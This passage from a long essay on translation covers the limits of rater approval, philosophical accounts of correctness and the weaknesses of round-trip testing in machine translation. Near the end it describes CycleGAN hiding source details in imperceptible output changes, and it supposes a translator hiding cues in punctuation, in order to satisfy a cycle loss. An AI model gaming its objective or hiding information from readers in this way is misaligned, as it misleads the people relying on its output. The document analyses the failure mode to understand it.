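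Credentials don't avoid the circle. Anyone can check whether a rater has a diploma without judging a translation, but examiners award the diploma because they approved of the candidate's translations, and the same question arises about the examiners' skill. Credentials also don't settle which verdict to accept when qualified people disagree. In the official WMT25 ratings for English–Japanese, professional translators and linguists put the human translation first, with 89.2 points to Gemini's 85.8. Zouhar and colleagues had other professional translators rate part of the same test set, and Gemini ranked above the human translation in all four versions of their main experiment. The human translation came fifth of ten when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three. The different selection of texts may explain some of this, but the raters' credentials are no basis for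 choosing between the two groups or between the displays.

Another option is to define skilled raters as those whose verdicts match, but agreement also depends on how much the translations differ in quality. Kocmi and colleagues had all raters for a language pair score the same set of translations and calculated the correlation between their scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, with three raters from a paid online crowd, and 0.23 for Chinese, with 39 professional translators and linguists. This difference doesn't show that the crowd was more skilled. The Arabic systems' average scores ranged from 0.9 to 78.5, so almost anyone could tell the best from the worst, while the Chinese systems' averages all fell between 70.5 and 88.4. For two other language pairs, English–Czech and Czech–German, Kocmi and colleagues list only one rater, so there was no agreement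 to measure.

Even under identical conditions, agreement shows only that raters judge alike. If only one rater in a group knows the word *constipado*, that rater lowers the agreement, and a campaign that selected raters for agreement would exclude that person.

A track record is the best of these answers. Some translations can be checked without relying on the rater's verdict, such as when the source gives a price of 40 euros and the translation gives 400, or when an organizer has deliberately replaced "improved" with "did not improve". A skilled rater could be someone who reliably judges such cases correctly. This test excludes the people who don't know *constipado*, as long as it includes a few words of that kind, and it can show that a certified professional is careless.

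Getting reliable judgments from skilled translators is also difficult. The WMT25 organizers dropped the quality checks of earlier years because they were expensive and not very reliable. They replaced them with a shared set of translations that shows how strict and consistent each rater is. The set has no answer key, so it can't show whether the judgments raters agree on are correct.

An answer key makes the definition no longer circular, but it also makes the definition depend on something other than approval. The translation with 400 euros is wrong because the source says 40, whatever the raters think, and raters qualify or fail by whether they catch the error. A defender can accept this for prices and negations and still hold that approval makes a translation correct where no answer key exists, for instance in matters of tone. But the defender then has to explain why success with prices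 should give a rater authority over tone. If the reason is that both require understanding the source, then the raters' judgments of tone are also claims about the source, and they could be wrong. A rater who catches every wrong number may also miss irony, and testing for that would require ironic sentences whose correct translations someone had already established.

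## Whether a translation can be right apart from anyone's judgment

Skilled translators approve "I have a cold" as a translation of "Estoy constipado", and the translation is correct. Do they approve it because it is correct, or is it correct because they approve it? Philosophers call this the Euthyphro contrast, after Plato's dialogue about piety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* recounts that Socrates and Euthyphro both accept that an action is pious if and only if the gods love it. Socrates thinks the gods love the action because it is pious, while Euthyphro thinks their love makes it pious.

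In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious actions because they are pious, or whether the actions are pious because the gods love them. Looking for a pious action that the gods don't love could not settle this, because both answers imply that there are none. The same problem can arise in choosing between the evidential view of translation, on which translators' approval is evidence that a translation is correct, and the constitutive view, on which their approval makes it correct. If skilled translators working in good conditions approved every correct translation and no incorrect one, their record would fit both views.

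### When judgment settles the matter

Colour is the standard example of something that may depend on how people respond to it. In 1989 Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts such as red. *Response-Dependence Theories* (Pettit 2005) defines the idea roughly as follows: something is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. People can know this a priori, by thinking about the concept without checking any red things.

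Crispin Wright's version concerns judgments, and it puts the conditions first:

If conditions are good, then (x is red ↔ the observer judges that x is red)

He puts the good conditions first because creating them can change the thing being observed. A red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room may turn green when someone switches on the light to look at it. Without the opening "if", the chameleon in the dark would not count as red, since an observer with enough light would judge it green. Replacing "is red" with "is a correct translation" turns the formula into a careful version of the approval definition, but leaves open which translations are correct when nobody is competent to judge them.

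Wright sets four further conditions because the formula can be true even if judgment doesn't make anything red or any translation correct. Colour meets these conditions, in his view, but translation meets them less well.

| Wright's condition | Colour | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| People can know the formula a priori | Anyone who has the concept of red knows that red things look red in good light | Whether careful experts ever share a mistake seems to be something to find out by checking |
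| "Good conditions" does not mean "whatever it takes to be right" | Daylight, normal eyesight and attention | "Skilled" must not mean "able to recognize correct translations" |
| The conditions do not presuppose the fact in question | Normal eyesight presupposes nothing about this object's colour | Knowing both languages includes knowing what *constipado* means |
| Nothing else explains why judgment and fact agree | Wright finds no other explanation | Experts may be right because they know what the words mean |

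A defender of the approval definition can fairly answer the objection about presupposition. Wright allows the observer to have the concept of red in advance, and knowing the words of a sentence doesn't yet settle whether a particular translation is correct. The fourth condition is harder to meet, because the experts' knowledge of the two languages so obviously explains their success.

Wright thinks shape fails too. People can see that a tile is square, but they can also measure its sides and angles, and the measurement overrides how the tile looks. People learn from experience that careful looking usually agrees with measuring. A translator's change of 40 euros to 400 can be checked in a similar way, since anyone who can read numerals can compare the two texts.

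There is also a position between Socrates and Euthyphro. Johnston explored the idea that being red is simply a disposition to look red, but he argued that few concepts work like this. People want to say that a tomato looks red because it is red, which is hard to say if being red is only a disposition to look that way. Pettit and Frank Jackson propose instead that people use the way things look to fix which property the word "red" names. The property can be purely physical, such as how a surface reflects light. Speakers who want to talk about the same property compare their verdicts and discount any that were distorted by something such as poor light.

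"Correct translation" could work the same way. Suppose a translator from Madrid disagrees about "Estoy constipado" with one from a place where *constipado* refers to the bowels. They can trace the disagreement to regional usage and discount the second verdict for a text from Madrid. Approval then helps to explain which relation between texts people call "correct", but any particular panel can still be wrong about whether a translation has that relation to its source. Ásta (2010) goes further in *Siding with euthyphro*, arguing that, on certain assumptions, showing that a concept is response-dependent can also show that people's responses confer the property itself.

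### Meaning, effect and purpose

If correctness is a relation between texts, someone has to say which relation it is. This is difficult with a Spanish riddle: "¿Qué hace una abeja en el gimnasio? ¡Zumba!" *Zumba* means "it buzzes" and is also the name of an exercise class. One translation is "What does a bee do at the gym? It buzzes." Another is "What do you call a bee that can't make up its mind? A maybe."

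One possible criterion is that a translation must have the same truth conditions as the original, meaning that both are true in the same circumstances. "Estoy constipado", said in Madrid, is true if the speaker has a cold, so "I have a cold" meets the criterion and "I am constipated" does not. The criterion doesn't refer to anyone's opinion of the translation, and it also rules out translations that get a price wrong or omit a negation. But it misses errors in forms of address. "Tienes razón" and "Tiene razón" can both mean "You are right", but the first is informal. A translator who uses it for a lawyer's "You are right, Your Honour" preserves the truth conditions but makes the lawyer sound disrespectful. The criterion also favours the version of the riddle in which the bee buzzes, even though English readers won't find it funny.

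Eugene Nida, an American linguist who worked for the American Bible Society, proposed dynamic equivalence, the principle that a translation should affect its readers in much the same way as the original affected its own. This criterion favours the indecisive bee and also explains why the judge should get the formal "Tiene razón". It is still independent of anyone's judgment of the translation, because a child who laughs at the joke is responding to a text and need not know that it is a translation.

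Problems arise when a translation keeps the effect of the original but changes its content. Paul tells the Christians in Rome to greet one another with a holy kiss. Nida spoke favourably of an English version that replaces the kiss with a hearty handshake. This gives modern readers the right impression of an ordinary, warm greeting, but it misinforms anyone who wants to know how early Christians greeted one another.

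The German scholars Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer judged a translation by its purpose, an approach called skopos theory, from the Greek word for "aim". By that standard, both versions of the riddle can be right, because a children's magazine needs a joke and a Spanish textbook needs the buzzing, perhaps with a note. People choose the purpose, but they can be wrong about whether a translation serves it.

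The medicine label "Puede causar somnolencia" means "May cause drowsiness", but a company that wants to sell more of the medicine might prefer to translate it as "Helps you sleep soundly", which may serve that purpose very well. Christiane Nord, a later skopos theorist, added a requirement of loyalty. Toury (1995) remarks in *The Notion of 'Assumed Translation'* that she introduced it as a moral principle, and he doubts that this was an improvement. Still, some such principle seems necessary to rule out the company's version. If loyalty forbids misleading readers about what the original says, it restores part of the old requirement to preserve meaning.

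### What a culture counts as translation

Gideon Toury, an Israeli translation scholar, thought it a mistake to look for one fixed relation between a source text and its translation. In *The Nature and Role of Norms in Translation*, Toury (1995) describes translators as people who have learned a community's norms, which are weaker than absolute rules but stronger than personal habits. The most basic norm concerns whether to follow the conventions of the source or those of the target culture. Toury calls a translation "adequate" if it follows the source and "acceptable" if it follows the target culture, so "adequate" here doesn't just mean that the translation captures the meaning. He concludes that norms determine the kind and degree of equivalence in actual translations.

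The holy kiss example supports his view. Readers in one period may expect scripture to stay close to the Greek, while readers in another expect it to sound natural. Studying the Greek more closely won't show which expectation is right. Cultures have also differed on whether a translator may work from an existing translation instead of the original, and on whether the translator should admit it.

Toury went further and included in his study any text that a culture presents or regards as a translation, whatever its origins. People who regard a text as a translation assume that an earlier text exists in another language, that the translator transferred something from it, and that the two texts are related in certain ways. These assumptions can all be false, because some writers have published "translations" of originals that never existed, and readers accepted them until someone exposed the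 invention.

One of his examples is the English notice beside the emergency brake on German trains, which ends "Any misuse will be punished". He takes it to be a rather literal translation of the German notice. The English wording belongs to the temporary community of travellers in Germany who read English, and not to Britain or America, which have their own standard wordings. Norms can explain why that community tolerates slightly odd English.

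Suppose, though, that the notice offered a reward for any misuse. Travellers might still regard it as a translation, and Toury would still study it as one, but comparing it with the German would show that it was wrong. His approach allows for this, because he wants to describe what people treat as translation, not define a correct one, and he expects researchers to find that two texts are sometimes not related in the way a culture assumes. His view therefore competes with an independent criterion mainly in cases like the kiss, where the original can reasonably be translated in several ways.

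### Quine's rabbit

The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised a more radical challenge. He doubted that sentences have the determinate meanings a translation is supposed to preserve. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist translating the language of a people who have had no contact with outsiders. The linguist has no interpreter, dictionary or related language to help. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess.

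The linguist has to ask questions to test the guess, because someone can say the word for "rabbit" on one occasion and the word for "animal" on another without showing that "animal" would have fitted both. To use the answers, the linguist must know which word means "yes". If the answers are "Evet" and "Yok", the linguist can repeat people's own remarks back to them. The word they usually reply with probably means "yes".

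The linguist then asks "Gavagai?" in many situations. Quine defined what these questions can reveal as the sentence's stimulus meaning, for one speaker at one time:

stimulus meaning = (stimulations that would prompt assent, stimulations that would prompt dissent)

For sight, a stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eye, so a convincing fake rabbit produces the same stimulation as a real one. The stimulation must also prompt the answer. A speaker who knows that someone is away tracking a giraffe will assent to a sentence saying so all day, whatever is in view, so what the speaker sees isn't prompting the assent. If the same stimulations prompt assent to both "Gavagai?" and "Rabbit?", and the same stimulations prompt dissent from both, the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning.

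Suppose a colleague translates "Gavagai" as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Whenever a rabbit is in view, part of a rabbit is too, so every answer that supports "rabbit" supports the colleague's version equally. "Rabbit time-slice", a brief stage in a rabbit's life, also fits the answers.

The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask the speaker whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to show that the word refers to the whole animal, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But the linguist has to translate "is the same as" too. If the colleague translates that expression as "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker's "yes" is just as consistent with "gavagai" referring to rabbit parts.

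So far, the argument concerns what the linguist can find out. Quine then relies on his view that there is nothing to meaning beyond what people's behaviour and dispositions to behave could show. If both translations fit all of that behaviour and all of those dispositions, no hidden fact makes one of them right.

"Rabbit" and "rabbit part" at least make the same sentences true. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains a broader argument by Quine in which rival translations can differ even in which sentences are true. Two scientific theories can agree on every possible observation and still differ about what nobody can observe. Suppose both linguists have matched all the speaker's observation sentences with their own. One can then translate the rest so that the speaker holds the linguists' own theory, while the other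 translates them as a different theory that fits the same observations. A sentence about something unobservable may then be true in one translation and false in the other.

### More than missing evidence

Quine claims that there may be no further fact to learn about which translation is right. This differs from the ordinary problem of having too little evidence. If a clay tablet breaks off in the middle of a sentence, scholars may never learn how the sentence ended, but it did end in some way.

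Noam Chomsky objected that all theories go beyond their evidence. Physicists don't conclude from this that there are no facts about physics, so linguists shouldn't conclude that there are none about translation. Quine replied that choosing a physical theory settles, within that theory, what the facts are, but that even someone who knew the whole truth about nature would still have several translations to choose from. His reply depends heavily on the assumption that only behaviour matters to meaning. Someone who thinks that a speaker's thoughts also fix what a word means can accept the rabbit example and conclude only that the linguist has considered too little.

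Others have attacked the example itself. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed the idea of asking the speaker further questions. A similar test checks how speakers combine words. If they refuse to say "white gavagai" of a brown rabbit with one white foot, "rabbit part" looks like the wrong translation, since the foot is a white rabbit part. But the colleague can keep "rabbit part" by translating their word for "white" as "part of a white animal". Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard argue that such adjustments are always possible, however odd the results.

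Robert Kirk objects that Quine's broader argument either relies on the rabbit argument or fails to prove its conclusion. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock point out that Quine's reasoning also applies to English, so there would be no fact about what English speakers themselves mean by "rabbit". Most people will find this harder to accept than any of Quine's premises.

Donald Davidson, Quine's best-known student, accepted some indeterminacy but drew a milder conclusion. His interpreter has to build a theory that gives the truth conditions of every sentence in the language, such as:

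"Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining.

Two constraints limit the options. The theory must fit what speakers hold true across the whole language, so the interpreter can't take *Schnee* to mean "grass" if people use it where there is snow. The interpreter must also follow a principle of charity, making speakers as intelligible as possible and treating them as broadly rational, with beliefs much like the interpreter's own.

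Interpreters still have choices to make. If someone calls emeralds "blue", an interpreter can take the word to mean "green", or take it to mean "blue" and conclude that the speaker is mistaken about emeralds. An interpreter can even take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and all the same sentences will come out true as long as they also take "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities.

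Davidson compared this to measuring temperature. Twenty degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same weather, and having two scales doesn't make temperature unreal. A reading of 20 degrees Fahrenheit would still be wrong, since that is well below freezing. The comparison works better for the Rome example than for the emerald one, where the choice determines whether the speaker has said something false.

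### What survives if Quine is right

Even on Quine's view, most conceivable translations are wrong. Dolan (1967) summarizes the doctrine as saying that a translation manual (a complete scheme for pairing sentences) faces real empirical constraints, but that these are always loose enough to allow conflicting manuals. For example, "Lo, an owl" fails as a translation of "Gavagai" because speakers say "Yok" when they see an owl.

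The manuals that remain may differ in ways that don't show in the translation. Quine's example from a real language is the Japanese for "five oxen", which contains a numeral, a noun and a small word called a classifier. On one account, the noun means "ox" and the classifier belongs with the numeral. On another, the noun means "cattle" in general and the classifier works like "head" in "five head of cattle". Either way, the whole phrase translates as "five oxen". In a passage from Understanding Society's *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine denies that either account is right or wrong.

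"I am constipated" also fails as a translation of "Estoy constipado", which people in Madrid will say when they have a blocked nose and nothing wrong with their digestion. A linguist can't feel another person's cold, but Quine notes that people learn to use "Ouch" correctly although their teachers see only the wince. Sneezing could serve as the same kind of evidence for a cold. Quine also holds that translations can diverge less when a sentence is firmly linked to what people sense, so translations of a remark about a cold can differ less than translations of one about divine grace.

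In another passage that Understanding Society quotes, Quine says that likeness of meaning is determinate only so far as it is "settled in principle by people's speech dispositions, known or unknown". The dispositions that exclude the wrong translation, "I am constipated", are those of Spanish speakers using Spanish and English speakers using English. Nobody has to be disposed to approve a translation. So meaning can depend on people, as a defender of the human definitions says, without depending on translators' verdicts. Ten translators can all be wrong about how people talk in Madrid, even if nobody has noticed.

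### Errors and matters of style

The approval definition is more plausible for style. Whether "I have caught a cold" reads better than "I am down with a cold" seems to depend only on how competent readers respond. Patrick Todd makes a similar point about humour in an abstract from PhilArchive's *moral response dependence*. It seems that we could never discover that nothing people have laughed at was really funny. By contrast, we can easily imagine discovering that every expert had misread a price.

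Asking whether all the experts could be wrong is therefore a useful test, though it doesn't always give a simple answer.

| Choice | What could settle it | Could every expert be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| "400 euros" for a source that gives 40 | The number in the source | Yes |
| "I am constipated" for "Estoy constipado" in Madrid | How people there use the word | Yes |
| "Tienes razón" to a judge | How Spanish speakers take informal address in court | Yes, if they misjudge the custom |
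| The indecisive bee for the bee at the gym | The purpose, and whether readers laugh | About the laughter, yes; about the purpose, only if someone else has set it |
| "I have caught a cold" or "I am down with a cold" | Perhaps only readers' preferences | Probably not, if the experts are typical of those readers |

Forms of address show why the line between style and error doesn't neatly match the line between manner and content. Addressing a judge as *tú* in a Spanish translation doesn't change the facts of the case, but it insults the judge, and a translator can fail to foresee that. Going from Spanish to English is harder. When two characters in a novel change from *usted* to *tú*, English has only "you", so the translator may have them start using first names instead. The characters have become closer, which is a fact about the novel, and a translation that doesn't convey it loses something.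 Whether first names are the best way to convey it may depend only on what good readers prefer.

Irony also raises some translation questions that have a right answer apart from anyone's judgment and others that may not. If a Spanish author ironically calls a filthy hotel *encantador*, every expert could miss the irony and approve "comfortable enough" as a translation, but it would still be wrong. If the experts recognize the irony and disagree only about whether to use "charming" or "delightful", there may be no correct answer.

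## Round-trip translation: what it tests and what it cannot test

Even if a translation's correctness doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, a developer still needs a way to check it. One way is to translate it back into the original language and compare the result with the original text. This requires neither a reference translation nor a rater who knows both languages, and human translators do it too. But the result can match the original even when the translation is wrong, and can differ considerably from it when the translation is correct.

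### The condition and the loss

Let f be the system that translates from the source language into the target language, and g the one that translates back. Cycle consistency is the requirement that g(f(x)) be equal or close to x for every source text x. The full version also starts from the other language and requires f(g(y)) to be close to y. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, give the usual loss, which training makes as small as possible:

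L(f, g) = average of |g(f(x)) − x| + average of |f(g(y)) − y|

"Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation Using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks" explains the idea with an English sentence translated into French and back, but its system, CycleGAN, works on images, turning horses into zebras and photographs into paintings. Its round-trip loss adds up the pixel differences between the original image and the one converted back. Sentences have no direct equivalent of pixel differences, so for text developers use an overlap score such as chrF, or −log P(x | f(x)), where x is the original and f(x) is its translation. This second measure is small when the back-translation model g gives the original a high probability.

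"Back-translation" often refers to a way of making training data rather than to a round-trip test. *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (2015) starts with text that people wrote in the target language, has a machine translate it into the source language, and mixes the resulting pairs with human translations. If the English text is "I have a cold", the machine may write "Tengo un resfriado", and the new system learns to translate the Spanish into the English.

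f learns to minimize half of the loss, the part that measures how far f(g(y)) is from y, while g stays fixed. Because g learned from human translations, it usually translates an English sentence into Spanish with roughly the same meaning. When developers train both systems on the full loss, f and g can adapt to each other, and nothing in the formula requires their translations to match the judgment of people who speak both languages.

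### Six dictionaries, one of them right

Suppose Spanish and English had only three sentences each. There are six ways to pair them off, and the table lists all of them.

| "Estoy constipado" | "Tengo hambre" | "Tengo sueño" | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have a cold" | "I am hungry" | "I am sleepy" | 3 |
| "I have a cold" | "I am sleepy" | "I am hungry" | 1 |
| "I am hungry" | "I have a cold" | "I am sleepy" | 1 |
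| "I am sleepy" | "I am hungry" | "I have a cold" | 1 |
| "I am hungry" | "I am sleepy" | "I have a cold" | 0 |
| "I am sleepy" | "I have a cold" | "I am hungry" | 0 |

If f translates with one of these dictionaries and g translates back with the same one in reverse, every sentence comes back unchanged, even with the two dictionaries that are entirely wrong.

The same thing happens with any number of sentences. Start with a correct pair of systems, f and g, that passes every round trip. Let π be any permutation of the target sentences, meaning a rule that swaps them around without losing or repeating any, and let π⁻¹ be the rule that undoes it. Now define two new systems:

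f′(x) = π(f(x)) and g′(y) = g(π⁻¹(y))

The new round trip is

g′(f′(x)) = g(π⁻¹(π(f(x)))) = g(f(x)) = x

so it succeeds for every source sentence, and the same cancellation works in the other direction. Galanti, Benaim and Wolf (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with WGANs*, use this argument to show that the cycle condition can't identify the right mapping. They add that the ambiguity doesn't depend on the size of the training set. In the dictionary example, more sentences even add wrong solutions, since ten sentences have 3,628,800 possible dictionaries.

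A round trip can be perfect even if f's output isn't English. This happens if f and g both return "Estoy constipado" unchanged, or if f writes the sentence backwards and g reverses it again.

A perfect score shows that f gives different source sentences different outputs, and that g can recover each source from its output. The test therefore measures whether information survives, and it is good at catching omissions. If f leaves "hoy" ("today") out of a sentence about not going to the office, g usually cannot restore it.

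### False passes and false failures

"Estoy constipado" can go wrong in both directions. The table assumes that the speaker is in Madrid and has a cold.

| Translation by f | Back-translation by g | Same as the original? | Is f's translation correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have a cold" | "Estoy constipado" | Yes | Yes |
| "I am constipated" | "Estoy estreñido" | No | No |
| "I am constipated" | "Estoy constipado" | Yes | No |
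| "I have a cold" | "Tengo un resfriado" | No | Yes |
| "I have a cold" | "Tengo frío" ("I am cold") | No | Yes |

The test is right in the first two rows. In the third, both systems treat *constipado* and "constipated" as equivalents, so the second mistake cancels the first. This is quite likely when both directions rely on the same data or the same model. In the fourth, neither system has made a mistake, but "Tengo un resfriado" has no word in common with the original. Its chrF score against the original is about 0.11, while the wrong translation in the third row gets a perfect 1. In the last row, only g is at fault, but a developer who sees only the two Spanish sentences can't tell.

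A developer who tests many sentences may still discover the shared error. Suppose f also correctly translates "Estoy estreñido" as "I am constipated". Two Spanish sentences now have the same English translation, and g can return only one of them, so one round trip must fail. But if g returns "Estoy constipado", the correct translation fails the test and the wrong one still passes.

Someone who speaks only Spanish could compare the original with the back-translation by meaning instead of wording, and would accept "Tengo un resfriado". That removes some false failures but does not catch the false pass, where the two Spanish sentences are identical.

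Even with the best possible g, some correct translations also fail the round trip because the target language doesn't mark a distinction that the source language does. For example, the informal "Tienes razón" and the formal "Tiene razón" both become "You are right". If 70% of such sentences in the source are informal, g can restore at most 70% of them given only the English. Cycle consistency is therefore not necessary for correct translation, and the permutations show that it is not sufficient either.

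Round-trip translation has the same problem with images. *Image-to-image Mapping with Many Domains by Sparse Attribute Transfer* (2020) gives the example of removing a man's facial hair and then adding some again. Both changes can be reasonable even if the result doesn't match the original photograph. StarGAN, a rival system trained for cycle consistency, did not change the picture at all, which the paper attributes to the cycle-consistency requirement.

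### Dual learning

Since the round trip alone accepts so many wrong answers, methods that train on it need something else to exclude them. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, added a fluency score and a start on human translations. They describe training as a game between two players who each know one language. Applied to Spanish and English, it goes like this:

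1. Take a sentence s from ordinary Spanish text.
2. Have f produce a few likely English translations. Xia and colleagues used two.
3. Score the fluency of each translation m with a language model trained only on English.
4. Score how well g recovers the original, using log P(s | m).
5. Combine the two scores into a reward.
6. Adjust f so that translations with a high reward become more likely, and adjust g so that s becomes more probable given m.
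7. Repeat the process from an English sentence.

The reward is

r = α · (fluency score of m) + (1 − α) · log P(s | m)

with α set to 0.005. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the player who receives the translation may be unable to check whether it is correct, because that player never sees the original.

This example uses invented numbers to show how a wrong translation can receive a higher reward than the correct one. The fluency scores are log-probabilities, so a score closer to zero means more natural English.

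| Translation m | Fluency score | P(s \| m) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am constipated" | −12 | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| "I have a cold" | −8 | 0.05 | −3.02 |

"I have a cold" is the more natural sentence here, but g divides its probability among several good Spanish versions and gives "Estoy constipado" only 5%. To offset this, the fluency score would have to favour the correct translation by about 460 points rather than four. Because α is so small, the fluency score mainly penalises long stretches of gibberish.

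Most of the protection therefore probably comes from the human translations. Both systems first learned from 12 million English–French sentence pairs, or from a tenth of them in a second experiment. Xia and colleagues then started with human translations as half of each training batch and gradually reduced that share to zero. A system that already translates fairly well is far from a random permutation, and training changes it in small steps.

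The method improved translation. Trained on only a tenth of the pairs, the French–English system scored as well on BLEU as an ordinary system trained on all of them. *Dual Learning* (2020) later reported gains even where the reconstructed sentences were far from perfect. But if the human translations pair *constipado* with "constipated", both systems learn the error at the start, and each successful round trip reinforces it.

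### Learning without parallel text

The smaller experiment in dual learning still used 1.2 million sentence pairs. A year later, two groups trained translation models without any, using shared word representations instead: Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017), and Lample, Conneau and colleagues in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017).

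Software can represent each word as a point, placed according to the words that tend to occur around it. "Doctor" is then close to "hospital" in English, and *médecin* is close to *hôpital* in French. Because many such patterns are similar in both languages, a program can align the two sets of points and pair nearby words to make a dictionary. Artetxe and colleagues start by matching numerals, which look the same in both languages. On their larger data sets, Lample and colleagues obtained dictionaries that were 84% accurate for French–English and 77% accurate for German–English.

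Lample and colleagues first use the dictionary to translate word by word, which turns a French caption about a busy street into "a photo a street crowded in city". They then train a new model on two tasks. In the first, software drops about one word in ten from a sentence and moves others by up to three places, and the model has to restore the sentence in the same language. The second task is a round trip, in which software damages a machine translation of a sentence and the model has to recover the original.

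At the same time, another network learns to predict a sentence's language from the model's internal representation of it. The model learns to make these predictions fail, so French and English sentences end up with similar representations. The improved model then translates all the text again, and the process repeats. After three rounds, the caption reads "a picture of a crowded street in a city".

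Damaging the sentences prevents the model from copying them word by word, which it could do without learning anything about the language. Artetxe and colleagues damage their sentences by swapping neighbouring words. They explain that the round trip also fails by itself, because a model that starts from random settings produces meaningless translations, and the easiest thing to learn from those is to ignore the input and write fluent text.

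Shared word representations add evidence about how people use words, which the round trip lacks. In text from Spain, *constipado* should occur near words for coughs and fever, which would place it close to "cold" even though it looks like "constipated". Artetxe and colleagues also keep separate entries for words spelled alike in the two languages, so that French *chair* ("flesh") isn't automatically treated as the English word "chair".

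This evidence seems to matter a lot. In one English–French test by Lample and colleagues, removing the round-trip task lowered BLEU from 27.5 to 25.4, and removing the pretrained word representations as well lowered it to 8.8. But they note that similar representations don't guarantee that each sentence corresponds to its translation. In *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2018), Lample, Ott and colleagues later built simpler systems that combine a careful starting point with language models and repeated back-translation.

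### Wrong translations that read well

A fluency test can exclude copying and gibberish. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) reward only the reconstructed sentence, so they check separately that the intermediate translation isn't nonsense. It remains unclear how much even a perfect fluency test could exclude.

Imagine a test that compares everything f writes with real English and detects any difference in how often a text occurs. A permutation π of English texts passes it exactly when

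P(π(y)) = P(y) for every text y

where P(y) is how frequent y is. Suppose that in the three-sentence example people say "I have a cold" half the time, "I am hungry" 30% of the time and "I am sleepy" 20%, and that the Spanish sentences have the same frequencies as their translations. Only the correct dictionary then reproduces the English frequencies. If "I am hungry" and "I am sleepy" each have 25%, two dictionaries pass, and if all three sentences are equally common, all six do. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, prove that two equally probable items are enough to give a cycle-trained system a second perfect solution.

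In real languages, the swaps likely to pass a round-trip test are between words of similar frequency that occur in similar contexts. Suppose f translates *martes* ("Tuesday") as "Wednesday" and *miércoles* ("Wednesday") as "Tuesday", and g reverses the swap. A Spanish sentence saying that the meeting is on Tuesday becomes "The meeting is on Wednesday", which g translates back into the original Spanish. The English sentence is fluent but gives the wrong day.

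A perfect test would probably detect this swap, because people write that Wednesday comes after Tuesday much more often than they write the reverse. Exact symmetry between two words must be unusual, but near symmetry is common, and real fluency models are trained on limited text and often score one sentence at a time.

Artetxe and colleagues' system made a mistake of roughly this kind. In a French sentence about the number of people killed in October, it translated *octobre* as "May" and changed 1,073 deaths to 1,064, although it got "April 2008" right. One sentence doesn't show that the system consistently swapped October and May, and Artetxe and colleagues describe the errors as a difficulty with preserving concrete details. But a reader with only the English would have no reason to suspect either error.

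Galanti and colleagues suggest why such systems don't do much worse. They argue that keeping networks as simple as possible removes the ambiguity, because a network that shuffled whole sentences at random would have to memorize the shuffle, while a translation that follows regular patterns is simpler. However, their experiments are on images, and swapping two weekdays is hardly more complicated than translating them correctly, so simplicity may not rule out that error.

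Moriakov and colleagues also trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. The simplest solution was to leave each digit unchanged, but the network tended to learn a permutation instead, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. They suspect that the network's design influences how often this happens.

A little parallel text helps because it links particular words across the two languages. In the example with three equally common sentences, one known pair reduces the six possible dictionaries to two, and a second pair leaves only the right one. In real text, a single pair containing *martes* and "Tuesday" can rule out the weekday swap, but not the swap of October and May. Artetxe and colleagues gained one to three BLEU points by adding 10,000 sentence pairs. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues,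 2026) proves that one pair can be enough for continuous data such as images, but only under assumptions about how the two kinds of data are related.

### Information hidden in the output

A network can also pass the cycle test by hiding the original in its output. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained a CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, as a map should, but the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph.

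When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the maps, they found faint variation in areas that looked empty. The network had stored details of the photograph there, in changes too small for people to see. Altering the map by about three brightness levels out of 256 drastically changed the reconstruction, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction.

The cause is the same as in the false failures. Many photographs, with different roofs and trees, correspond to the same correct map, so an ordinary map can't contain enough information to restore the photograph. The loss penalizes the network when the restoration fails, so training rewards any output that carries the missing details, whether or not a reader of the map can use them.

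A translator can hide information in its choice between wordings that readers treat as equivalent, much as an image can hide it in faint pixels. A translator trained on the round trip could write "You are right" for "Tiene razón" and "You're right" for "Tienes razón", and the reverse translator g could learn to treat the apostrophe as a sign of informality. With a less natural code, such as a comma for one form and a dash for the other, g would still recover the exact Spanish, but an English reader could not tell how formally the characters were speaking.

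## Round-trip translation in evaluation and training

Although a round trip can pass a wrong translation and fail a correct one, it could still be informative on average over many sentences. Experiments on this usually compare two scores:

round-trip score = average of M(g(f(x)), x)

forward score = average of M(f(x), r)

M is a similarity measure such as BLEU, and r is a reference translation of x. If systems with higher round-trip scores also have higher forward scores, a developer without reference translations can use the round-trip score to estimate the forward score.

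### Why round trips got a bad name

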